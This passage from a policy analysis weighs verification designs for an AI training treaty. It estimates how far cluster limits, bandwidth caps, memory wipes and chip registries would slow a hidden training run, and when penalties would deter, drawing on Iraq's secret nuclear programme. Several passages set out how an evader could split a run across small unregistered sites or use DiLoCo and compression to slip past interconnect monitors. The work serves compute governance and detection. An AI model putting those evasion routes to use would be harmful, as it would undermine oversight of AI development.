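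The chance of finding a site also depends on its size. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, while one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside. An evader could put its 544 chips in six containers instead of 34 small sites. This would cut exposure from 69 node-years to about 12, and probably less, because fewer replicas waste less compute. But each container would be well over the treaty's registration limit, so its owner could no longer claim the site was legal. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes and checks on who has held each chip could work even against small clusters, because they don't depend on seeing the building.

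### When delay matters more, and when cost does

Delay matters most when the evader is racing other developers. If open developers' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, finishing six months late sets an evader back as much as using 3.9 times less compute. At the 1.5-fold yearly growth that Rahman assumes for software under the treaty, the same delay is equivalent to using only 1.2 times less. An evader in a race might therefore triple its sites from 34 to 101 to finish a year earlier, even though this wastes more compute and exposes it to more risk, but it would have less reason to do so under the treaty.

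How much the delay matters also depends on how long the agreement lasts. If an open run takes 90 days, an evader with a penalty multiplier of 4.3 and no extra chips needs 387 days. Under a six-month agreement, the evader would get the model sooner by waiting and then training openly, which would take about 270 days in total. Under a ten-year agreement, the extra ten months of training hardly matter. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until superintelligence can be developed safely, so an evader would have no set end date to wait for.

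Cost is the tighter constraint for a firm with a fixed budget and plenty of time. With $50 million for hardware, it could equip about 55 sites and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in roughly 540 days. If a rule doubled the cost of each site, the firm could afford only 27, and the run would take about 860 days. That is longer than the 740-day limit, so the firm would get more from a shorter run that started later. A state could pay the higher price and lose no time, provided it could still get the chips.

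## Comparing verification designs by the loss they force

The same rule can ruin a firm with a fixed budget but barely slow a state, so a verifier can rank designs only for a particular evader and run. The size of the run matters too. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing Koopmanschap and Barten's paper, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a number of FLOP or H100-equivalents below which governments can no longer enforce it.

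A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Fix the evader's chips, budget and deadline, and the quality of the model it wants.
2. List the routes that the design leaves open, and estimate what each would cost for a model of that quality.
3. Divide the cost of the cheapest route by the cost of an open run. The result is the loss the design forces.
4. Set that loss beside the burden on people who obey the rule.

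Suppose a company has 740 days to train a model as good as one from an open run of 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In one data centre it would need about 126 GH200 chips, or $7 million of hardware at Rahman's prices. Spreading the run over 34 sites too small to register raises the cost to $31 million, a forced loss of 4.3. But if the verifier can't detect one building holding 126 chips, the company can break the registration rule and pay $7 million. Satellites miss sites far larger than that building, so a limit on cluster size forces a loss only if chip tracking, informants or inspections make the single site too risky.

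### Limits on cluster size and memory

Early cluster limits were far too high to force anyone to split a run. Under US Executive Order 14110, in effect until January 2025, a proposed rule set the reporting threshold for clusters at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster just below that size could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in a month. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 6,300 times lower. By Rahman's estimates, that limit forces a loss of 1.3 at 10²⁴ FLOP and 4.3 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

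Both limits apply only to computing speed, so a site can stay within them and still have a lot of memory. Fifty A100s are within the treaty's original limit but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, more than three times as much as 16 H100s. Rahman therefore proposed the memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes that the draft treaty now includes. He estimates that it would reduce the largest model an unregistered site can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the evader would then need about five times as many sites and pay 50% more.

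The memory threshold does nothing at 10²⁴ FLOP, because Rahman's two-site design for that run already complies.

Rahman rates the burden on honest users as low, because ordinary workstations, standard servers with eight H100s and most rendering farms fall below the threshold. He also writes that only clusters with 4,000 gigabytes or more would have to register, which contradicts the threshold of 1,280 gigabytes. The lower threshold would cover a laboratory with nine GH200s, or one with 17 A100s, which together have only a third of the computing speed the treaty allows. The treaty would also require these laboratories to move their chips to a monitored facility, so the burden is probably heavier than Rahman suggests.

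### Caps on internet speed

Slower links also raise the cost of hidden sites. Rahman calculated the cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ FLOP of centralized-equivalent compute at several internet speeds:

| Link at each site | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute of an equally good open run (FLOP) | Cost per 10²⁴ FLOP of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 16 | $12.9 million | 5.7 × 10²⁴ | $2.3 million |
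| 300 megabits | 23 | $18.6 million | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | $4.1 million |
| 100 megabits | 34 | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $4.8 million |
| 30 megabits | 168 | $119 million | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | $19 million |
| 10 megabits | 3,082 | $2.79 billion | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | $294 million |

Going from 1 gigabit to 100 megabits multiplies the penalty by only 2.4, while going from 100 megabits to 10 multiplies it by about 90, or by 61 after allowing for the better model.

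The last figure looks too high. Between 30 and 10 megabits, the link slows threefold but the cost rises 24-fold, because the simulator switches to its pipeline design, in which the chips sit idle most of the time. An evader who kept the 30-megabit design and accepted some idle time would need three times as many sites, or perhaps four or five times as many after the extra loss from more replicas. That would cost around $500 million. Rahman notes that low-communication training remains workable at lower speeds.

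Capping internet connections at 10 megabits per second would force a larger loss than any limit on cluster size or memory, but Rahman rejects the cap as unenforceable. Each hidden site holds hundreds of thousands of dollars of hardware, so its owner could easily afford a fast connection, and there are too many broadband customers to audit. The government would therefore have to slow everyone's internet to far below current speeds. Rahman rates this burden as extreme and expects the cap to be ineffective against states.

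### Limits inside declared data centres

A verifier has more control over the links in a data centre it already monitors. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a prototype interconnect limit. They connected two servers, each with two A100s, by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link, and software on each server recorded how much data crossed it. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote an earlier proposal for such limits, supervised the work.

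Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained two small language models across both servers, which produced an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second. Text generation with a 70-billion-parameter model produced about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation reached 700 kilobytes per second, while video generation needed less because the chips spent longer computing each clip. They chose a limit of 1 megabyte per second, or 8 megabits, which is close to the slowest link in Rahman's table.

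They then tried to evade the monitor by training with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. The monitor easily detected these bursts because it was set to flag sustained traffic above 1 megabyte per second.

Detecting a burst of traffic is different from slowing a training run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that a reasonable limit would make training prohibitively slow, "e.g., 100x", but they did not measure the slowdown. Their traffic figures suggest a smaller one. The ordinary run sent 10 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second, so it must have lasted about 80 minutes. If the DiLoCo run took as long, it averaged 20 megabytes per second, and a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would have made it about 20 times slower.

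Compression, which they did not test, would reduce the slowdown further. A pod of 128 H100s training a 100-billion-parameter model with Covenant-72B's compression and 30-step interval would compute for 5.6 minutes between exchanges, then need 46 minutes to send its update at 1 megabyte per second. Even if the chips kept computing during the exchange, training would be about 8 times slower. Ordinary training would be nearly 18,000 times slower at that speed, but no evader would choose it. At the limit of 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart suggested, the eightfold slowdown would become 65-fold.

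A stricter limit also harms honest users more. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack of 72 GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, could need 1.4 megabytes per second for its text, above their limit. A 128-chip pod generating images at the same rate per chip as their two-chip server would need about 45 megabytes per second. The verifier would have to raise the limit for such customers, and hidden training could use the extra bandwidth. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit, so the verifier needs a trusted way to let approved models through.

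Sarbakysh and Moskvin list other weaknesses. Their software runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify its readings. The limit does nothing about training inside a single pod, and it may not stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. They also tested only small models on four GPUs. Others have begun to work on some of these weaknesses as engineering problems. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that the engineering firm Amodo Design has built limiters into network hardware for single trays of chips. Lucid Computing, which has a commercial interest in the idea, proposes in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* a device at the edge of each pod that restricts average traffic over intervals of about a minute.

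Sarbakysh and Moskvin call interconnect limits promising, whereas Rahman rejects bandwidth caps, but they are considering different links. Rahman considers an evader that trains at hidden sites over consumer internet, where a cap would burden millions of households and the evader could pay to get around it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would restrict links between chips that the operator has declared. The verifier knows where those links are, and the limit burdens only data centres, but it has no effect on sites the verifier doesn't know about.

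Kulp and colleagues (2024) proposed Fixed Set chips, which can communicate at high speed only with an authorised group of other chips. The hardware would enforce this limit even if the owner moved the chips to a hidden site. Rahman says that this would directly block the communication between sites that DiLoCo needs, but that is true only if the chips also restrict slow links, since his own 34 sites use 100-megabit lines. Current chips lack the feature, and owners can't add it later without suitable firmware, so an evader could keep using today's chips until they wear out.

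### Recomputation, memory wipes and proof of work

Other designs check what the chips are doing, and they need to be very accurate. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that existing prototypes would hardly slow training, and gives thresholds for three stronger measures. The author thinks any one of them would be enough:

- Recomputing outputs must leave less than 0.01% of a server's traffic available for data the verifier can't account for.
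- Memory wipes must happen every few minutes.
- Proof of work or proof of memory must show that declared work accounts for more than 95% of a machine's computation.

To recompute outputs, the verifier records the traffic in and out of a server and repeats a sample of the declared work. Chips don't always round numbers the same way, so the repeated output may differ slightly even when the operator is honest, and the verifier has to tolerate some mismatch. The post puts the tolerance of current prototypes at 1%, which is 100 times the 0.01% needed. On a link of 1 megabyte per second, a 1% tolerance leaves 10 kilobytes per second that could carry hidden data, and a 0.01% tolerance leaves 100 bytes per second. The compressed update in the 128-chip example would take three days to send at the first rate and ten months at the second.

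This design works with existing chips. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* explains that the verifier needs to trust only the taps that record the AI hardware's traffic, not the hardware itself. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* keeps the overhead low by checking random samples from records that the operator has committed to in advance. Secrecy is the bigger problem. A commenter noted that recomputation seems to require giving an adversary the model's weights, and the post's author agreed that this is a "big downside", though researchers are working on ways to share only part of a model.

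A memory wipe deletes any hidden model along with everything else in the machine. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes how to prove that the operator has done the wipe, using a timed test much like the one Monfared and colleagues designed. The machine fills its memory with numbers computed from a seed that the verifier supplies, then must return some of them faster than it could recompute them.

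Amodo Design estimates from tests on H200 chips that wiping one tray of a newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting disks. Wiping a tray with 15 terabytes of disk storage could take more than 24 hours, because the drive the firm tested slowed to an average of 160 megabytes per second. Both times are far longer than the few minutes the post requires.

Less frequent wipes might be useful against large models. The 1,120 gigabytes needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model would take 13 days to reload over a link of 1 megabyte per second. One 43-minute wipe a day would therefore stop that run and take 3% of an honest user's chip time, provided the disks are outside the wiped machines and connect to them only through the same slow link. The much shorter interval matters for small models, which the operator can reload quickly.

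Proof of work is a strict form of compute accounting, and existing measurements fall somewhat short of 95%. At best, a power meter could still miss 5.9% hidden work, and the memory test by Monfared and colleagues covers only 75% of an H100's memory. Honest inference often leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so operators would have to fill that capacity with useless calculations and pay for the electricity.

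The post's rough guess is that developers would need at least a year to invent training methods that work under any of these measures, or less if AI systems speed up the research. This is one person's estimate after about a week of work. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a one-year delay is as bad for the evader as a penalty multiplier of 15, but if it grows 1.5-fold, the delay is only as bad as a multiplier of 1.5.

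The author originally doubted that anyone could develop these measures at short notice, but later issued a correction calling this feasible and expecting some prototypes within months. The correction listed recomputation and proof of memory as probably workable.

### When some chips are unmonitored

None of the designs for declared data centres covers undeclared computing resources. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes recording all of a cluster's traffic for later checks, puts such resources "fully outside" its scope. An evader who has them can train at full speed, however strict the rules are in declared data centres.

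Take again the company with 500,000 chips that would use 100,000 of them for an open run. If a share u of its chips is uncounted and the verifier's design makes training on each monitored chip s times slower, then

slowdown = 100,000 / (500,000 × u + 500,000 × (1 − u) / s)

| Slowdown on each monitored chip (s) | 5% of chips uncounted | 1% uncounted | 0.1% uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
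| 100 | 3.4 | 10 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 18 | 100 |
| No training possible | 4.0 | 20 | 200 |

If 5% of the chips are uncounted, no design for monitored chips can slow the run more than fourfold. Once a design slows monitored chips 100-fold, replacing it with a perfect design would lengthen the run by less than a fifth, whereas cutting the uncounted share to 1% would make the run three times as long. A tenfold slowdown on monitored chips achieves little in any column because the company can compensate by using its 400,000 other chips. All these figures assume that the work divides perfectly among the chips.

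The 95% threshold for proof of work rests on similar reasoning. The post assumes a developer may keep about 5% of its compute in secret data centres, so reducing hidden work on monitored machines much below 5% would do little to help the verifier.

A chip registry directly addresses the uncounted share. Rahman favours one in which chips also prove their location by answering coded messages from servers at known places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. If many chips stopped answering, the verifier would know that something was wrong. Most chips already in use can't prove their location this way, and newer training methods let an evader combine old, unregistered chips with new ones.

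Inspectors could look for hidden projects without any new hardware. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and telemetry. They could learn of a run by reading its plans instead of inferring it from traffic, and they could enforce limits on reinforcement learning. The commentary argues that this would reveal few secrets that states couldn't already steal, though companies may well dispute this. It doesn't estimate how much the inspections would slow an evader, and the proposal still relies on chip sales records, satellite images and electricity data to find projects outside the known companies.

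### The designs side by side

The losses below are in different units because the studies measured different things. The burden ratings for cluster limits, internet caps and the registry draw on Rahman's judgements.

| Design | Loss forced | Evidence | New hardware | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 1.3 times the compute at 10²⁴ FLOP, 4.3 at 10²⁵ | Simulation, extrapolated from small runs | None | Low |
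| Add a 1,280-gigabyte memory threshold | 50% more cost at 10²⁵ FLOP, nothing at 10²⁴ | Same simulation | None | Low to moderate |
| Cap internet speed at 10 megabits | Up to 90 times the cost at 100 megabits | Same simulation, probably too high | None | Extreme |
| Limit links between pods to 1 megabyte per second | About 8 times slower, perhaps less | Test on four chips, plus arithmetic | Trusted limiters | Low for text, high for images |
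| Fixed Set chips | Same as a link limit of equal speed | No test | New chips | Similar to a link limit |
| Recompute outputs | Delay of a year or more | One author's guess, and prototypes fall short | Trusted taps | Possible exposure of weights |
| Wipe memory every few minutes | Delay of a year or more | Same guess, and tests are far too slow | None for the chips | Very high with current methods |
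| Proof of work above 95% | Delay of a year or more | Same guess | None for the chips | Extra electricity |
| Classify telemetry | Not measured | Detection tests on up to eight chips | Tamper-proof counters | Low |
| Meter power and re-run declared work | None guaranteed now, 8.5 times slower with every assumption | Measurements on one chip model | Trusted clock readings | Moderate |
| Registry with location checks | 4 times slower if it misses 5% of chips, 20 times if it misses 1% | Arithmetic for one company | New chips or firmware | Low |
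| Inspectors inside companies | Not estimated | Argument only | None | Very high |

The best verification design depends on the size of the training run it is meant to prevent. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, an evader needs only about 80 uncounted H100s and a year, so link limits and recomputation in declared data centres hardly matter, and finding hidden chips helps the verifier most. To complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run within a year, the evader needs about 8,000 H100s. A company that has hidden only 1,000 would need its monitored chips for most of the work, so strict limits on those chips would slow it greatly.

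## How large a penalty deters companies and states

The penalty of disguising a run deters a developer only if it makes obeying the rule the better choice. Hiding the 34-site run raises its hardware cost from $7 million to $31 million, which might stop a small company but would hardly matter to a state. A state has more reason to worry about the delay and getting caught.

### The condition for deterrence

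The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. In his model, people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money and p the chance of conviction, the offender expects

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

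where U is how much the offender values a given income. For someone who cares only about the average outcome, the offence is worth Y − p × f.

In a hidden training run, Y is the value of the model minus the extra cost of getting it. The rule therefore deters the evader if

G < K + p × S

Here G is the value of the hidden model after allowing for its delay and lower quality, K is how much more the hidden run costs than obeying, p is the chance of detection and S is the sanction. Under a ban, obeying means not training at all, so K is the whole cost of the hidden run. Under a law that only requires tests and reports, the developer could train openly, so K is the difference in cost between the hidden run and an open one, minus the cost of the tests and reports.

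Becker's offender keeps the income even after a conviction. An evader caught during training would probably lose the model too, so it gets G only if it escapes. The condition becomes (1 − p) × G < K + p × S, or

p > (G − K) / (G + S)

The right-hand side is the smallest chance of detection that deters a developer from hiding a training run. The verifier doesn't have to catch anyone if hiding costs more than the model is worth, but it has to catch nearly everyone who hides a run if the cost and the sanction are both small compared with the model's value.

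Game theorists apply the same test to inspections. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspections deter if the inspected party expects to gain less from cheating than from obeying. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, add that the inspector can gain by announcing a strategy and committing to it. Without a commitment, an inspector who expects everyone to obey is tempted to save money on inspections, which makes cheating attractive again.

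Becker also compared raising the chance of conviction with raising the punishment by the same percentage. A higher chance of conviction deters more if offenders like risk, and a harsher punishment deters more if they avoid it. Judges commonly believe that certainty matters more than severity, and the studies Becker cites of seven serious crimes in the United States mostly agreed. These findings may not apply to governments, but a developer that expects to lose a race unless it takes risks might also accept bad odds. Better detection would deter such a developer more than a proportionally harsher penalty.

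Becker found that the cheapest policy against risk-neutral offenders combines a tiny chance of conviction with a huge fine, because police cost money and fines don't. This would not work well against hidden training, because laws cap fines, a company can't pay more than it owns, and no ordinary court can fine a foreign government. Trade sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, so an evader may doubt that those countries will follow through.

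### The same run for a company and a state

Suppose a ban forbids the model that the 34-site run would produce. Without the ban, a company could have earned $500 million by selling the model. Because the company can't advertise a banned model, it would use it internally, two years late, for a gain of $100 million. A state would value the same model at $10 billion today, but that value halves with each year of delay, to $2.5 billion after two years. The company faces a sanction of either $1 million or $60 million, and the state faces trade losses of $20 billion.

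All these values are invented. The table shows how likely detection must be to deter each actor, assuming the actor buys enough extra hardware to offset the penalty and still finish in two years.

| Penalty multiplier | Hardware cost | Company, $1 million sanction | Company, $60 million sanction | State, $20 billion sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7 million | 92% | 58% | 11% |
| 4.3 | $31 million | 68% | 43% | 11% |
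| 10 | $70 million | 30% | 19% | 11% |
| 20 | $140 million | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The company gives up at a multiplier of about 14, even if nobody is looking for the disguised run. Cost alone would deter the state only at a multiplier of about 350. Within the range that the simulations and experiments support, the penalty hardly changes the state's decision unless the state runs short of chips and has to accept a longer run.

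In this example, the state can be deterred with a lower chance of detection than the company only because its sanction is eight times the model's value, while the company's is less than the model's value. If the state's sanction were $1 billion, the verifier would have to catch the state 71% of the time to deter it.

### Penalties under current law

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An evader who spends $31 million on a run disguised to evade a limit on cluster size pays $24 million more than an equally good open run would cost. The maximum fine exceeds this extra cost for any company with a turnover above $800 million. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the fine could reach $600 million.

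A large company that has decided to break the law might therefore prefer hiding to paying. But the Act doesn't forbid the model, so the company could also train openly and do the required safety evaluations and adversarial testing. Hiding would save money only if these cost more than $24 million. Hidden training would also take two years, while competitors who complied could train in months. Hiding makes more sense if the company expects test results that would delay or prevent the model's release.

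California's SB 53 has much weaker penalties, at most $1 million per violation. Rahman estimates that the hardware for evading it would cost $3.8 billion, but that is for 10²⁶ FLOP of centralized-equivalent compute, and the law counts every operation. About 125 sites like those in the 34-site run could perform 10²⁶ operations in two years, with hardware costing roughly $113 million. Even at that lower cost, a regulator would have to prove more than 100 separate violations for the fines to match it.

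A company willing to break SB 53 would therefore do better to train in its ordinary data centre and risk the fine. Larger fines would change this calculation, but better chip monitoring would not. Neither law limits cluster size, so a company could also train on one large cluster and not report the run. Rahman's figures show the burden of hiding from a stricter verifier than either law provides.

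Large companies could afford those costs. $3.8 billion is two weeks of capital spending for a company that spends $100 billion a year on data centres. Rahman calls the extra costs "economically unpalatable" at present, but thinks developers may pay them if regulation starts to hold back their work.

A company also risks more than a fine. Business customers may ask how it trained a model and leave if they learn that it lied. Its staff can resign, talk to regulators or join a competitor. Baker and colleagues note that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on the number of accomplices and their continued loyalty. At the higher of the per-person leak rates that Grimes estimated from past scandals, a run known to 300 employees would have a 7% chance of being exposed each year.

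Penalties for individuals could deter executives when a fine on the company would not, since shareholders bear most of a fine. Becker points out that the same prison sentence usually costs high earners more because they lose more income. A state can protect its officials from foreign courts, so penalties for individuals work mainly against companies.

### What Iraq paid for secrecy

Governments have accepted very inefficient methods to keep weapons programmes secret. In the 1980s, for example, Iraq tried to enrich uranium for a bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and Iraq wanted more than 90%. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which sends a beam of uranium ions through a magnetic field. The field bends the paths of the lighter uranium-235 ions more sharply, so the machine can collect the two isotopes separately, in small batches.

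Iraq turned to this method after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), by two of the United Nations inspectors who investigated a decade later, estimates that Iraq had put $5 to 10 billion of equipment and labour into its whole nuclear programme, which employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) gives 400 scientists and $400 million for the programme before the attack. Most of that growth reflects greater ambition, so we can't treat the rise in spending, which was up to 25-fold, as the price of secrecy.

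The method was wasteful. *Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, says that nobody had used it for 45 years because it was uneconomic. Enriching uranium for a power reactor this way would take five times as much energy as the reactor could produce from it. The CIA's *Iraq* (2002) calls the technique "antiquated" but also Iraq's most successful enrichment method.

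Secrecy explains part of this choice. According to *EMIS Procurement* (2003), from the website Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks, most of the technology was unclassified and the main equipment was not on export control lists. Iraq rejected another method, gaseous diffusion, partly because it expected the purchases to attract attention. Its first large plant, at Tarmiya, needed almost 1,500 high-voltage power supplies. Iraq feared that an order that large would alarm foreign governments, so it bought about 40 from seven companies and set out to copy them. But Iraq also had plenty of cheap hydroelectric power, and the programme's technical leader had experience with accelerators and magnets. No source separates the penalty Iraq accepted for secrecy from the effects of these other reasons.

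Iraq made slow progress. It needed specially made soft iron for the magnets and could not produce it at home until June 1990. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, only 8 of the 70 large separators planned for Tarmiya were working, at a plant that would have cost $2 to 3 billion. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile*, Iraq later declared that it had made about 1.3 kilograms of enriched uranium by this method, with an average enrichment of 7.2% at one site and 3% at the other, far below weapon grade.

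Iraq's 1988 plan called for a first weapon in 1991. Davis and Kay judged that Iraq was still 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one. Weapon designers who met at the request of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear material, thought bottlenecks could have delayed a working bomb by at least three years. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the secret route was harder and slower and suffered from "gross inefficiencies", but that Iraq still reached the threshold of a nuclear capability within a decade.

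The inefficiency of electromagnetic separation did not expose Iraq's program. It may even have helped hide it, because Western experts had dismissed the method as unpromising, and some still doubted that Iraq relied on it after inspectors began to find the evidence. A verifier who assumes that nobody would accept a tenfold penalty could make the same mistake with hidden training runs.

Iraq also kept the secret better than you would expect from Grimes's figures. At his higher rate, 27,000 people would produce six or seven leaks a year. Many of the workers presumably didn't know what they were building, and a police state can frighten the rest into silence. Yet an engineer who fled in 1991 helped inspectors understand what they had found at Tarmiya.

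There were limits to what Iraq would spend. It studied putting reactors underground to protect them from air attack, then dropped the idea as too expensive. In 1988 it let a secret reactor project lapse because the enrichment programme needed the resources.

Iran has accepted even larger losses, though mostly from sanctions rather than secrecy. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, says that nuclear and other sanctions have cost Iran hundreds of billions of dollars in income over forty years. That is far more than the $3.8 billion of hardware in Rahman's most expensive design. Yet even after losing so much, Iran agreed in 2015 to cap its nuclear programme temporarily.

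### Where the nuclear comparison fails

We can't infer from these cases how many states a given penalty would deter. We know about Iraq and Iran because they went ahead, but a government that considered the penalty and gave up may have left no record.

Late detection is less useful against disguised training runs than against nuclear weapons programmes. A training run stopped halfway can still leave a usable model, whereas a state with half the uranium needed for a bomb can't build one. Inspectors can seize uranium and engineers can destroy a plant, but an evader can copy a finished model to many places within hours.

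Iraq could make many of the magnets and power supplies for its uranium separators, but a state can't easily make advanced AI chips in secret, which helps the verifier. However, an evader may already own thousands of suitable chips, whereas Iraq had to build its separators from scratch.

Iraq's delay also hurt it less than a similar delay might hurt an AI developer today. Enriched uranium would have been about as useful to Iraq in 1995 as in 1991. A model that arrives four years late may be of very little use if open developers keep improving their models.

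### Timely detection

Nuclear inspectors don't have to make cheating impossible. They need to discover it early enough for somebody to stop it. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the term "critical time" for the longest period within which an inspector must detect a violation to meet the aims of the agreement. For a hidden training run, the penalty is large enough if

length of the hidden run > time to detect it + time to respond

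Governments can set a target for the penalty that doesn't depend on how much the evader values the model. Suppose an undisguised run on the evader's chips takes 90 days, and governments need 120 days after detection to agree on a response and stop the training. Inspections take place every 30 days, and each has a 30% chance of exposing a disguised run.

| Penalty multiplier | Length of the hidden run | Inspections early enough to stop it | Chance of timely detection |
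|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 117 days | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 180 days | 2 | 51% |
| 4.3 | 387 days | 8 | 94% |
| 10 | 900 days | 26 | over 99% |

With these numbers, a penalty of 1.3 gives the verifier no useful time, while 4.3 is nearly as good as 10. If governments could respond in 30 days, a twofold penalty would leave time for five inspections and an 83% chance of detection, so a faster response can help as much as a larger penalty.

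The table assumes that the evader can't hide more chips to shorten the run. It also treats each inspection as an independent chance of detection, which is optimistic.

The Osirak reactor was itself a possible route to a bomb, but Reiter thinks inspections would have blocked it. Israel estimated that the reactor could produce about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year. The most compact bomb design needed about 5, so Iraq could have had enough for one in less than a year. The US Congressional Research Service thought that producing enough for a single warhead would most likely take 10 to 30 years. IAEA inspectors would have visited every two to four weeks, and French technicians worked at the reactor all the time. Diverting enough plutonium would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. France could have responded to a diversion by cutting off the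 fuel.

After the attack, critics of the inspection plans pointed out that Iraq had kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980 and could black out the cameras during a war. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed at the site in 1980. Nobody can settle the argument, because Israel destroyed the reactor before it started up. Iraq's electromagnetic programme was also slow, but it ran for almost a decade without detection because the IAEA checked only the nuclear material Iraq had declared. The agency could have asked for special inspections but, according to Davis and Kay, had never done so in any country.

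A state may also stop hiding and try to finish before anyone can react. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq planned to extract enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was monitoring. It hoped to have enough for one small bomb by the end of 1991, though its scientists did not expect to assemble the bomb before the end of 1992. Bombing in January 1991 destroyed the equipment it needed.

A state could do the same with AI. In the example above, a state with enough chips in declared data centres could expel the inspectors and finish an open run in 90 days, a month before the response took effect. The penalty for disguise would not slow this run, however large it was. To deter it, governments would need to be able to cut off power or disable the chips within weeks, or make the later sanctions outweigh the value of the model.

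### Can a modest penalty be enough?

Needing a few times as much compute is unlikely to deter anyone who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. Suppose a state values the model at $10 trillion instead of $10 billion. After a two-year delay, the model would still be worth $2.5 trillion, and a $20 billion sanction would deter the state only if the chance of detection were above 99%. Raising the compute penalty from 4.3 times to 1,000 times would add only about $7 billion to the cost. If the state also suspects that its rivals are cheating, it will see obeying the rule as accepting defeat.

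This is a strong argument against relying on cost alone. It is strongest under a treaty that everyone else obeys, because then even a very slow run can finish first. If rivals are training openly, though, a threefold penalty could remove most of the reason to hide, because a state that cares only about being first gains little from a model that comes second.

MIRI is more optimistic about modest losses because it expects them to make detection easier. An evader has to make up for wasted compute with more chips, sites or time, all of which leave evidence. Rahman similarly argues that a split run is harder to supply from the few chips that a good registry misses, because it needs more hardware than an open one. MIRI concludes that tracking existing chips, rewarding whistleblowers and holding surprise inspections make it "highly unlikely" that a large hidden run could stay secret, but gives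 no detection rates.

The earlier example can show when MIRI would be right. The state again values the model at $10 billion today, loses half of that value each year and faces a $20 billion sanction. It trains at 34 sites, and the verifier has a 1% chance per year of finding each one. Finding any of them would expose the run.

| Length of the hidden run | Value of the model at the end | Chance of detection needed to deter | Actual chance of detection |
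|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $7.1 billion | 26% | 16% |
| 1 year | $5 billion | 20% | 29% |
| 2 years | $2.5 billion | 11% | 50% |

A six-month run is worth the risk, but a twofold slowdown to one year changes the decision because it makes the model less valuable and gives the verifier more time. If the chance of finding each site is only 0.1% a year, however, even a two-year run has just a 7% chance of detection and is worth the risk. MIRI's argument therefore depends on how likely inspectors are to find each site.

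There is no accepted threshold for how large a penalty must be to deter. Scher and Thiergart judged that a state could tolerate training 20% more slowly, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin gave a hundredfold slowdown as an example of a prohibitive one. Neither pair derived its figure from what an evader would gain or lose. In this section's worked example, the multiplier that deters through cost alone is 14 for the company and 350 for the state, and both figures double if the model is worth twice as much.
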